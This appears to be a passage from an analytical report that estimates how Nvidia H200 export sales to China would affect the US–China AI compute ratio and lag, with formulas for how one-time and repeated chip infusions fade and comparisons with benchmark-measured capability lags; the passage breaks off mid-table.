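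The sales figure comes from Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive in November. She said, according to AsiaOne, that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. She gave no chip count, so the table assumes that an H200 costs as much as an H100. If it costs more, fewer chips were sold. Either way, $2.4 billion could pay for only a small part of the Hong Kong stockpile, so Nvidia probably still owned most of it. This fits an August report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Adding those 500,000 to the 600,000 would therefore count many chips twice.

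The last row rests on a source who said that "several" major companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Small batches also arrived through intermediaries. A sensible estimate for December 2026 is about 50,000 licensed H200s on the mainland, with a range of 20,000 to 100,000. That is about 1% of China's stock and 2.5% of what the January rule might have allowed. Kress said Nvidia had no current plans to resume shipments, so the number is unlikely to rise much unless Beijing lets in the chips from Hong Kong. If it did, and all 600,000 were running, China's stock would rise from 4.4 million to 5 million H100e and the compute ratio would fall from about 9 to 8.

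Orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia workstation card that can be sold to China without the H200's restrictions, are an even worse guide to deliveries. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) put total Chinese orders at more than 6 million, although Nvidia had indicated that it could make no more than 3 million for all customers worldwide in 2027. One large buyer expected China to receive about 700,000 by the end of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). By that estimate, a forecast based on the orders would be nearly nine times too high. Even at a generous 0.3 H100e per card, 700,000 cards would add only 210,000 H100e.

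Washington can also reduce China's compute while a sale is under way. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that new rules on 16 November barred foreign data centres from using advanced US chips to serve Chinese customers remotely. If the rules cut off the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, releasing every H200 in Hong Kong wouldn't make up for the loss.

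The rules could matter even more for future growth. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rules might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At the B300's price of $17,000 per H100e, that amount would buy 2.6 to 3.6 million H100e. Chinese developers would lose less than this, because some of the money would have paid for networking equipment or chips serving other customers. But their loss could still exceed the 1.9 million H100e that China adds in 2027 on its central growth path.

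### How large the proposed sales would have been

McGuire's three million H200s would have had a much larger effect at the end of 2025 than they would today. Then, the United States had about 15 million H100e and China about 2 million. Adding 3 million to China's stock would have cut the US-to-China ratio from 7.4 to 3. The same chips would now cut it from about 9 to 5.4.

His comparison with the largest data centres is also out of date, which shows why the size of a proposed sale is hard to interpret without a date. He calculated that if four Chinese companies split the chips equally, each could build a data centre with 750,000 H200s, about three times as powerful as the largest site then running. The largest site is now Colossus 2, with nearly 1.2 million H100e, so a data centre with 750,000 H200s would be a little over 60% as powerful.

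### A cap on an ageing chip

The January rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when it took effect, so Nvidia's later products don't qualify. A given number of H200s becomes a smaller share of American compute every year. Two million equalled 13% of the American stock at the end of 2025 and equal 5% today. On the slowing growth path, they would equal 2.3% at the end of 2027 and 0.6% at the end of 2030.

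McGuire's figures show the same decline in share, even though the number of chips rises. His three million H200s are about 9% of the computing power he expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and his 4.5 million are 3% of what he expects it to produce in 2027. Epoch AI's lower estimate of Nvidia's production would make the 2026 share 13%.

The number of chips the cap allows may also stop growing. Nvidia would have to sell 4 million H200s to American buyers for half of US sales to equal 2 million. It made only 4 to 5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, and McGuire cites reporting that about a fifth were Hopper chips. The 2 million estimate therefore makes sense only if it counts US sales over several years. On that reading, the cap will level off as American buyers switch to newer chips. If the limit instead applied to each year's sales, it would fall towards zero.

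This would change if Washington kept adding newer chips to the list. Officials have reportedly discussed selling China chips about 18 months behind the best available. AI Frontiers warns that the gap would narrow further if the 50% limit applied to more powerful products. In the extreme case, China could buy half as much new compute as the United States every year. The ratio of US to Chinese compute would then gradually fall towards 2, or below 2 counting China's own production.

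AI Frontiers proposes limiting sales by the ratio of US to Chinese compute instead, with a target of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar has proposed allowing exports only while the United States has at least ten times as much AI compute as China. With US and Chinese stocks of 40 million and 4.4 million H100e, his rule would currently block all sales, while a target of 8 to 1 would allow 600,000 H200s. But if China has only 3.7 million H100e, as this year's supply estimates suggest it might, the 8 to 1 target would allow 1.3 million. A modest underestimate of China's stock would therefore more than double the permitted sale, and China would keep the extra chips after analysts corrected the estimate.

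### When American buyers lose chips

A sale to China can also reduce the number of chips that American companies get, because TSMC and the memory makers have limited capacity and could use it to supply either country. To prevent this, the January rule requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making chips for China won't divert foundry capacity.

Nvidia's recent behaviour suggests that its supply is tight. Radar Digital reports that China will receive few RTX Pro 5500s because Nvidia is prioritising its most advanced and profitable processors. When Nvidia stopped selling H200s to China, Kress said its overall revenue wouldn't suffer because customers were already waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. If other customers will take whatever Nvidia can make, each extra chip for China probably means less supply for another customer.

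The size of the loss depends on what the factories would have made instead. An H200 has one large processor die and 141 GB of HBM, while a B300 has two large dies and 288 GB. The capacity for two H200s could therefore make roughly one B300, which provides 2.5 H100e instead of 2. Each H100e sold to China would cost other buyers about 1.25. American companies receive about 78% of new compute, so their share of the loss would be close to 1 H100e. With full diversion,

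compute ratio = (leading state's stock − infusion) ÷ (trailing state's stock + infusion)

If three million H200s were diverted from American buyers to China, the United States would have 37 million H100e and China 7.4 million, a ratio of 5.0 instead of the 5.4 expected without diversion. For a sale of this size, China's gain matters much more than the American loss. Diversion becomes important when the sale is very large. China would need 35.6 million more H100e to match the American stock without diversion, but only 17.8 million with it, which would leave both countries with 22.2 million.

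Full diversion is an upper estimate. Rubin chips use a newer manufacturing process than the H200, so the two compete less directly for TSMC's capacity, although both need HBM. TSMC has already made the chips now in Hong Kong, so if they were sent to the mainland, American companies would lose only the chance to buy them. Companies that can get Rubins may not want many H200s.

### Three cases to calculate

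The cases below start from stocks of 40 million H100e for the United States and 4.4 million for China in December 2026. They use H200s so that one chip equals one H100e.

| Case | Infusion | Compute ratio when the first chips start running |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 4.4 million H200s, once | 4.5 |
| Parity for a day | 35.6 million H200s, once | 1 |
| Yearly sale | 2 million H200s each year from 2027 to 2030 | Depends on growth during 2027 |

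In the first two cases, all the chips start running on 31 December 2026. In the third, each year's chips are running by the end of that year. The basic calculation assumes that every chip is additional, none wears out, and American buyers lose nothing. The calculation can then be repeated with a six-month delay, with 10% of the chips retired each year, or with every chip diverted from American buyers. Growth otherwise follows the slowing path for the United States and the central path for China, and Huawei's sales don't change.

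Doubling China's computing power is extreme but conceivable. It would take seven times as many H200s as there are in Hong Kong, or about 1.8 million B300s, which is nearly a fifth of the computing power Nvidia is producing this year. The H200s would need about 6 gigawatts of power, so assuming they all start at once is very generous to China.

The parity case couldn't happen in practice. It would take about a year and a half of Nvidia's entire output at the 2026 rate and about 50 GW of power. The world had only about 30 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2026. The case is still worth calculating because no realistic one-time sale could narrow the gap more.

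The yearly sale is closest to what policymakers have discussed. It delivers 8 million H200s over four years, nearly twice as many as the doubling case but much more slowly. Two million chips would slightly more than double the compute China adds in 2027. By 2030, when China adds 9.3 million H100e from other sources on its central path, the same number of chips would increase its yearly additions by about a fifth.

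## Calculating how long the narrowing lasts

A one-time infusion does not grow, while both countries keep adding chips, so how long it narrows the gap depends mostly on how fast those additions grow. The simplest calculation assumes that both stocks grow at the same constant rate and that no chip ever fails. It is worth doing first because it needs only the ratio between the two stocks, their growth rate and the size of the infusion, and the more realistic versions build on it.

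### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leading state has nine times as much compute as the trailing state, and its stock grows 3.3-fold a year. Its stock is now 3.3 times what it was a year ago and 10.9 times what it was two years ago. So a little less than two years ago, the leading state's stock was one-ninth of its current size, the same as the trailing state's stock today.

To get the exact figure, call the leading state's stock L and the trailing state's stock F. If L grows at a continuous rate g, then some time ago it was L × e^(−g × time), where e is about 2.718. The compute lag is the time that makes this equal to F. Dividing both sides by F and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

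compute lag in years = ln(L ÷ F) ÷ g

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 3.3-fold growth gives a g of 1.19. Dividing ln 9, which is 2.20, by g gives a lag of 1.84 years, or 22 months. Emberson reported this growth rate as the trend since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. With a seven-month doubling time, each halving of the compute ratio shortens the lag by seven months.

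Errors in the ratio change the lag only modestly, because the formula uses the ratio's logarithm. AI Frontiers puts the current ratio between 9 and 12, a range that changes the lag by only three months. The growth rate matters more. At the rate Epoch AI has found since 2024, 2.5-fold a year, a ratio of 9 means a lag of 29 months.

Growth hasn't been constant, so it is better to measure today's lag by finding when the American stock was as large as China's is now. American companies had about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. If their stock tripled that year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's did, they had about 5 million at the end of 2024. China's 4.4 million is slightly less, so the compute lag in December 2026 is about 25 months.

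### What one infusion does

Now give the trailing state an infusion of size I. After t years its ordinary stock has grown to F × e^(gt), and the infusion is still I. Its total is therefore larger than it would have been by a factor of 1 + (I ÷ F) × e^(−gt). Putting this into the lag formula gives

reduction in lag = ln(1 + (I ÷ F) × e^(−gt)) ÷ g

The term e^(−gt) shrinks over time, and so does the reduction. The table shows the lag in months after each of two infusions, assuming the leading state starts with nine times the trailing state's stock. One infusion doubles the trailing state's stock. The other is eight times the trailing state's original stock, which brings it level with the leading state.

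| Time since the infusion | Doubling, 3.3-fold growth | Parity, 3.3-fold growth | Doubling, 2.5-fold growth | Parity, 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 22 | 22 | 29 | 29 |
| Just after | 15 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 year | 19 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 years | 21 | 17 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 years | 22 | 20 | 28 | 23 |

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, an infusion that doubles the trailing state's compute cuts its lag by seven months, but more than half of that gain is gone within a year. An infusion large enough to bring full parity does so only for a moment, and a year later the lag is already about 10 months. It must be under 12 months because the trailing state still has as much compute as the leading state had on the day of the infusion, plus what it has bought since.

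After an infusion, the lag grows at a rate, in months per month, equal to the infusion's current share of the trailing state's stock. Just after an infusion that doubles the stock, that share is one half, so the lag grows by half a month per month. Just after the parity infusion, the share is eight ninths, so the lag grows by almost a month per month. A larger infusion therefore narrows the gap more, but the gap also reopens faster.

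### Flows, retirement and the condition for lasting parity

Chips do fail, and countries add them in yearly amounts that needn't match their existing stocks. A spreadsheet can handle both with one line per country:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − share retired) + flow

If the flow keeps growing at a steady rate g and chips retire at a continuous rate d, the stock settles at a fixed multiple of the flow. The purchases of s years ago were smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gs), and only e^(−ds) of those chips are still running. Adding up the surviving chips from every past year gives

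stock = flow ÷ (g + d)

When both countries have the same g and d, those terms cancel, and the ratio of their stocks tends toward the ratio of their flows, regardless of the size of the infusion. Lasting parity therefore requires equal flows. On the projections used here, China would have to add about 46 million H100e in 2027, as much as the United States, instead of the 1.9 million on its central path.

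The same projections show the stock ratio moving toward the flow ratio. In 2027 the United States adds 24 times as much compute as China, and the stock ratio rises from 9 to nearly 14. By 2029 the United States adds only 14 times as much, which is below the stock ratio of 16, so the stock ratio starts to fall.

An infusion fades faster when its chips retire. The number of its chips still in use falls at rate d while both countries' stocks grow at rate g, so the infusion's size relative to either stock falls at rate g + d. It halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + d) years. A retirement rate of 0.2 removes about 18% of the chips in a year.

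| Yearly growth of both stocks | Half-life without retirement | Half-life with d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | 6 months |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 14 months |
| None | Never halves | 42 months |

These half-lives describe the infusion's relative size, which is slightly different from its effect on the lag. With 3.3-fold annual growth and no retirement, the relative size of a parity infusion halves in 7 months, but the lag at that point is only about 6 months, compared with 22 before the infusion.

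At recent growth rates, retirement shortens the half-life by only a month or two, so an accurate growth rate matters more. Epoch AI has found signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. If growth fell to 1.5-fold, an infusion would stay important for about twice as long as at 2.5-fold.

A chip can also stop being useful for training frontier models long before it breaks. IFP found that developers had used each recent generation of AI chips to train frontier models for about four years on average, and it expected that period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation almost every year. Nvidia launched the H200 in 2024, so at the four-year average, H200s delivered in December 2026 would have roughly two years of frontier training left, although they could still run models for users after that.

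If the trailing state keeps its chips longer because it has fewer, the gap in stocks will be somewhat smaller than the gap in flows. Suppose both flows grow 1.5-fold a year, and the leading state retires chips at an annual rate of 0.3 and the trailing state at 0.1. If the leading state's flow is 10 times the trailing state's, its stock would eventually be about 7 times as large. Keeping old chips therefore can't produce parity by itself when the flows are so far apart.

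### When the two countries grow at different rates

With different growth rates, the lag changes even without an infusion. Let the leading state grow at rate g and the trailing state at rate h. After t years,

compute lag = (ln(L ÷ F) + (g − h) × t − ln(1 + (I ÷ F) × e^(−ht))) ÷ g

where L and F are the stocks at the start. The middle term widens the lag whenever the leading state grows faster. If its stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the trailing state's only doubles, the lag lengthens by nearly three months every year. A doubling infusion first cuts the lag from 29 months to 20, but after about 17 months it is back at 29 and still growing.

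This is why Huawei can make more chips every year and still fall further behind Nvidia, as it does in the forecasts by McGuire.

The infusion's own term contains h, the trailing state's growth rate, instead of g. So when the trailing state grows slowly, an infusion keeps it ahead of where it would otherwise have been for longer, even while the leading state pulls away. An analyst should report both how far behind China is and how far behind it would have been without the infusion, since the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

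Overtaking happens only if the trailing state grows faster for long enough. Without an infusion, it takes

years to parity = ln(L ÷ F) ÷ (h − g)

Suppose the leading state has 9 times the trailing state's stock, and that the trailing state's stock doubles every year while the leading state's grows 1.5-fold. The trailing state would catch up after 7.6 years. A one-time infusion that doubled its stock today would bring that date forward by about six days. Even if the infusion brought it to parity immediately, the leading state would pull ahead again, and the trailing state would finally overtake it less than two months earlier than it would have without the infusion.

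The effect is so small because the trailing state's ordinary stock is about 200 times larger by then. As a rule of thumb, the catch-up date comes earlier by the surviving part of the infusion divided by how much more compute the trailing state is adding per year than the leading state when they draw level. An infusion therefore matters more if the gap is closing slowly at that point.

China has a real chance of overtaking the United States under the most favourable combination of the paths projected earlier. If American companies keep adding 25 million H100e a year and China follows its optimistic path, their annual additions are almost equal in 2030. If China's additions then grow 1.5-fold a year, its stock passes the American one around January 2034, ignoring retirement. An extra 4.4 million H100e today would bring this forward by about three weeks, and an extra 35.6 million by about seven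 months. In this scenario China reaches lasting parity through its own production and an American slowdown rather than through the influx.

### Sales that repeat

A sale that repeats every year raises the trailing state's flow, so it can change the ratio the two stocks tend to. Let r be the flow ratio without sales, and let s be yearly sales as a share of the leading state's additions. If the leading state's own purchases don't fall,

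new flow ratio = r ÷ (1 + s × r)

If r is 25, close to the 24 projected for 2027, yearly sales worth 10% of American additions would bring the ratio down to about 7. China would add 3.5 units instead of 1 for every 25 the United States adds.

If each unit sold to China meant one less for American buyers, the ratio would be 22.5 to 3.5, or 6.4.

Yearly sales also limit how large the American lead can become. Even if China made no chips of its own, sales worth 10% of American additions would keep the long-run ratio from exceeding 10. A target ratio therefore determines how much can be sold each year. With r at 25, sales could equal 8.5% of American additions for a long-run ratio of 8, the lower of the targets AI Frontiers suggests, or 6% for a ratio of 10. In 2027, those shares would be about 3.9 million and 2.8 million H100e. The amounts would have to fall as China's own production caught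 up.

If officials underestimated China's compute and allowed too large a sale, the damage would probably fade fairly quickly, given these half-lives. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the sale has 40% of its original relative weight after one year and 16% after two. Repeating the mistake every year would be much more serious.

How long the narrowing lasts depends on whether the influx is repeated. If the lowest flow ratio in IFP's estimate, 1.2, applied to 2027 alone, China would add about 38 million H100e that year, more than Nvidia's whole output in 2026. The stock ratio would be 2.0 at the end of 2027 and 3.3 a year later. If the flow ratio stayed at 1.2 every year, the stock ratio would keep falling towards 1.2.

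### The three cases on projected growth

The table uses the central projections for the doubling, parity and yearly-sale cases, with the American stock on its slowing path and China's on its central one. Each cell gives the compute lag in months, then the compute ratio. The lag is the time since the American stock was as large as China's is at that point, assuming steady growth within each year.

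| Date | No infusion | Doubling | Parity | 2 million H200s a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 25 months, 9.1 | 18 months, 4.5 | 0 months, 1.0 | 25 months, 9.1 |
| December 2027 | 33 months, 13.7 | 28 months, 8.0 | 11 months, 2.1 | 30 months, 10.4 |
| December 2028 | 41 months, 16.0 | 37 months, 10.9 | 22 months, 3.3 | 37 months, 11.2 |
| December 2029 | 48 months, 15.4 | 45 months, 11.8 | 32 months, 4.5 | 44 months, 10.9 |
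| December 2030 | 54 months, 14.1 | 52 months, 11.9 | 42 months, 5.7 | 51 months, 10.6 |

If the influx doubles China's stock of chips, China's lag still exceeds today's 25 months within a year. Even after the parity infusion, which no factory could supply, the lag passes 25 months in the spring of 2029. But the benefit over receiving no chips lasts longer than in the equal-growth example. Two years after a doubling, the lag is still four months shorter than it would have been without the influx, because China's own stock grows slowly on this path and takes longer to dwarf the infusion.

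In the parity case, the ratio in December 2030 is 5.7, clearly better for China than today's, but the lag is much longer than today's. American growth has slowed by then, so a given ratio corresponds to a longer lag.

The lag can also be misleading. As long as China has less than 40 million H100e, the lag depends only on China's stock and on what the United States has already built. If American building slowed after 2026, China would catch up faster, but every lag in the table outside the parity column would stay the same, while the ratios would reflect the slowdown immediately.

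A forward-looking measure avoids this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models agreements to pause AI development, separates the calendar lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still remain ahead. Its definitions concern AI capability, but the same distinction works for compute. On the central path, China has 24 million H100e at the end of 2030. If its flow grows another 75% in 2031, as it does in 2030, China matches today's American stock around the end of that year. Its catch-up time is therefore about five years, more than twice its lag. The doubling infusion shortens the catch-up time by about three months.

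Changing the assumptions about the chips makes little difference to the doubling case. If the chips start running six months late, the shortest lag China reaches is about 23 months instead of 18, but nothing changes from the end of 2027 onwards. Retiring 10% of the infusion each year adds less than a month to any lag. If all the chips come from American buyers, the ratio on the first day is 4.0 instead of 4.5.

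China has already had a smaller influx of this kind. Its stockpiles of foreign processors and memory let Huawei make roughly 900,000 H100e of chips over 2025 and 2026, about a fifth of China's present stock. If Huawei couldn't have made those chips otherwise, the stockpiles have shortened today's compute lag by about two months, and the reduction will shrink to about one month by the end of 2028.

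### Counting the months near the leader

A temporary narrowing can still matter if something important happens while it lasts. A developer might train a model that it couldn't have trained otherwise, or a government might negotiate from a stronger position. For judging these effects, the time China spends within a chosen distance of the leading state is more useful than its lag in some later year.

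With equal growth, the lag stays within D years for

time = ln((I ÷ F) ÷ ((L ÷ F) × e^(−gD) − 1)) ÷ g

A negative answer means the infusion is too small to bring the trailing state that close. The table uses a ratio of 9 and 3.3-fold growth.

| Distance from the leading state | Months within it after a doubling | Months within it after parity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 7 |
| 12 months | 0 | 15 |
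| 18 months | 7 | 28 |

Whether the doubling looks important depends largely on how close to the leader a rival must be to pose a threat. If the threshold is 18 months, the sale adds seven months of exposure, but if it is a year, the sale adds none.

In the central projections, the one-time doubling keeps China within two years of the American stock for about seven and a half months, and the one-time parity infusion does so for 26 months. Selling China two million H200s a year never brings it that close, although it delivers nearly twice as many chips as the doubling and leaves China with a slightly shorter lag in 2030.

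The date of the narrowing matters too. Anthropic argues that the opportunity to lock in an American lead won't necessarily stay open for long, and builds its scenarios around 2028. If that is right, seven months of narrowing in 2027 could matter more than several years in the 2030s.

In Gan's model, for example, the follower starts six months behind in capability and gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as the gap closes and it has less to learn. If it starts with the same gap but has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Deterring it from secretly breaking an agreement would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

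In Gan's main example, both countries would be willing to pay for the monitoring an agreement requires only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so equal compute would make the agreement unworkable. He chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the 6.9 months isn't a forecast. He also assumes that the follower keeps equal compute, whereas the effect of a one-time influx would start shrinking immediately. With 3.3-fold growth, a trailing state that had just reached parity would have about two thirds of the leading state's compute after 4.4 months. Even so, a few months near parity could make an agreement harder to sustain.

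### Common errors

The most serious mistake is to apply the growth rate to the one-time influx. A forecaster adds 4.4 million H100e to China's stock and then multiplies the total by 3.3 every year. The lag drops from 22 months to 15 and stays there, so a one-time delivery looks like a permanent gain. This would be correct only if China's yearly purchases also doubled and stayed doubled. The forecaster should apply growth only to ordinary yearly purchases and carry the influx forward separately.

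Comparing one country's total stock of chips with the other's annual additions doesn't measure the gap between them, and it can give widely different lags. The American stock of 40 million H100e is about 45 times Huawei's output in 2026, which would imply a lag of 38 months if stocks grow 3.3-fold a year. This year's American additions are less than 6 times China's whole stock, which would imply a lag of about 17 months.

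Measuring an infusion only against the trailing state's production creates a related problem. In McGuire's comparison, three million H200s exceed what China could produce until 2028 or 2029. This shows how large the sale would be for China, but not how long the gap with the United States would stay narrower, because the comparison doesn't include American growth.

It is easy to divide by the growth factor instead of its logarithm. Dividing ln 9 by 3.3 gives a lag of 8 months, but the correct calculation, ln 9 divided by ln 3.3, gives 22 months.

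Cumulative sales are also a poor substitute for the stock of working chips. If chips start operating one or two quarters after they are sold, an analyst who compares U.S. sales with China's working chips will overestimate China's lag by roughly two to five months.

National totals also give the wrong lag for individual projects. At growth of 3.3-fold a year, the fivefold national advantage that AI Futures Project assumes implies a lag of 16 months. The strongest projects in its scenario differ by a factor of only 1.5 to 2, which implies a lag of four to seven months, close to the three to six months it predicts.

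Forecasters can also overestimate the narrowing by counting chips that never arrive. Two million H200s, the most the January rule might have allowed, would cut a 22-month lag by nearly four months, but about 50,000 reached the mainland, which cut it by three or four days.

One quarter of sales does not establish a yearly flow either. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, which would come to almost $10 billion over a year. But Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company has left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. A model that treated those sales as a permanent addition to China's flow would have wrongly predicted a lasting change in the compute ratio, because they turned out to be a single small infusion.

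## Converting compute into a capability lag and checking it against models

With a US-to-China compute ratio of 9 and stocks growing 3.3-fold a year, China has about as much compute as the United States had 22 months ago. But most estimates from 2026 put its best models only two to nine months behind US models. Better algorithms explain much of the difference, because a Chinese developer with early-2025 levels of compute can still use the methods of late 2026.

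### Adding algorithms to the formula

If the leading state's stock grows at rate g and the efficiency of its algorithms at rate a, its effective compute, the product of the two, grows at g + a. If every improvement reaches both countries at once, the ratio between them is still L ÷ F, but the leading state took less time to grow by that ratio:

capability lag in years = ln(L ÷ F) ÷ (g + a)

The formula holds regardless of how much performance each extra unit of effective compute adds. It requires only that more effective compute makes models better, and that both countries get the same performance from the same amount of it.

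*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so *a* is ln 6, or 1.79. With *g* at 1.19, a ratio of 9 gives a lag of 2.20 ÷ 2.98 years, or about 9 months. The table shows how the lag, in months, changes with other rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Lag before an infusion | Lag just after China's stock doubles | Saved at first | Saved a year later |
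|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 15 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 3-fold | 11.5 | 8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 6-fold | 9 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 7.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag and reduces the number of months that an infusion of chips saves. At sixfold progress, an infusion that doubles China's compute saves about three months at first and one month after a year. In the central projections, where China's own compute stock grows slowly, it still saves about two and a half months after a year.

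The weak point is the assumption that algorithms reach both countries at once. AI Futures Project argued that neither side can keep a large algorithmic advantage, but a laboratory can keep a new method secret for a while. If each improvement reaches China after a delay of τ years,

capability lag = (ln(L ÷ F) + a × τ) ÷ (g + a)

Each month of delay in China's algorithms adds about 0.6 months to the capability lag, so a six-month delay raises it from 9 months to 12. In the extreme case, China's algorithms date from when the United States had the chip stock China has now. The delay then equals the lag, and the formula again gives 22 months. A constant delay doesn't change how much an infusion of chips shortens the lag.

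In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. About 16,000 H100s could perform that many in three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. China has the equivalent of 4.4 million H100s, so its national stock hardly limits a single training run of that size. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If laboratories find better algorithms by running large numbers of experiments, the country with more chips will tend to find them first, and the other will lag at least somewhat.

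The formula can also use the compute ratio between laboratories instead of countries. Parrack's estimate of 3.5 to 1 between leading laboratories gives a lag of 5 months, and the Institute for Progress's estimate of 10 to 1 between the top five laboratories on each side gives a little over 9 months.

### How analysts measure the lag

Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023 comes from its Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on a single scale. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Epoch gives each test a difficulty and a slope, gives each model a capability, and chooses the values that best fit all the results in

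expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Once every model has a capability estimate, an analyst can look up when an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one.

Models come out every few weeks or months, so the estimated lag is usually a range. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. scaling01 placed it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which had come out 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. In Epoch AI's data from September, Kimi K3 still falls between the two.

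That lag is backward-looking. The forward-looking lag is how long China will take to match today's best American model, which has to be forecast. scaling01 did this for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April under a restricted programme, by extending the trend lines of Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai. On those trends, both companies would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its launch, with a range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

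The compute formula also gives a longer forward lag, because China's stock grows more slowly than the American one. If h is China's growth rate,

forward lag = ln(L ÷ F) ÷ (h + a)

On the central path China's stock grows only 1.4-fold in 2027, so the forward lag is about 12 months, compared with 9 looking back.

Moonshot seems to have beaten the forecast. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and found that the company's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considered roughly equal to Mythos Preview. Testers had K3.1 Pro by 27 October, less than seven months after the Mythos launch. The two indices don't weigh the same skills, so this is only a rough check.

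### Why the published figures disagree

One reason is that analysts pick different Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI considered the model the most capable Chinese one it had assessed. Epoch's scores imply almost the same lag, 8.5 months. But Moonshot had released a better model, Kimi K2.6, a few days earlier, and Epoch's scores put that one only about five months behind. CAISI's figure is therefore a good estimate of DeepSeek's lag but probably overstates China's.

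The lag also depends on the skill being tested. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models at tasks such as developing software exploits. Open, or open-weight, models are ones that anyone can download, and the best are Chinese. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

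Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) bases the claim that the gap has closed on a different kind of evidence, votes on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In March 2026, the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference the report gives as 2.7%. Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which only differences have meaning, so adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. A difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That fairly measures how similar the models seem to ordinary users, many of whom ask questions that either model can answer, but it doesn't measure how many months of progress separate the models.

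Arena doesn't show steady convergence either. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the best American model, so the gap had grown by March 2026. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers improve their Arena rankings partly by adapting to the site. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap was around 3%, the lowest on record. Converting this percentage into months requires knowing how quickly American scores were rising.

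The shortest estimates of the gap come from comparing release dates. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it trailed only those two on one popular index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, with a gap of a couple of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a model that ranks third soon after the leaders come out is still behind them. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four, because he expected the model to do worse in practice than on tests.

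The method of calculation can also change the estimated lag by several months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and by 8 points on its index. The frontier has advanced about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The results differ because American scores rise in jumps. An older American model can score well above the Chinese model it is compared with, which shortens the lag in months without changing the gap in points.

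The newest dated measurement of the lag comes from Raschka. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro for download on 4 November, the first American model to match its score was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because Moonshot had released nothing better and the lag grows daily until a Chinese developer releases a better model. Raschka's comparison covers only downloadable Chinese models, so the lag could be shorter for a closed one.

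### Did the lag widen?

The American lead in compute grew in both 2025 and 2026. China added roughly 1.2 million H100e in 2025, counting smuggled chips, which implies it had about 0.8 million at the end of 2024. American companies had about 5 million then, or about 6 times as many. That ratio rose to 7.4 a year later and is about 9 now. Under the formula, with constant growth rates, the capability lag should have widened from about 7.4 months to 8.8 months.

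The table compares predicted lags with measured ones for the best Chinese models at five dates, using Epoch AI's scores. The shorter measured lag counts from the first American model that matched the Chinese one, and the longer counts from the last record-setting American model that fell short of it. The predictions assume that the compute ratio rose steadily between the year-end estimates.

| Chinese model | Release | Points behind the best American model | Measured lag, months | Predicted lag, months |
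|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.3 | 7.4 |
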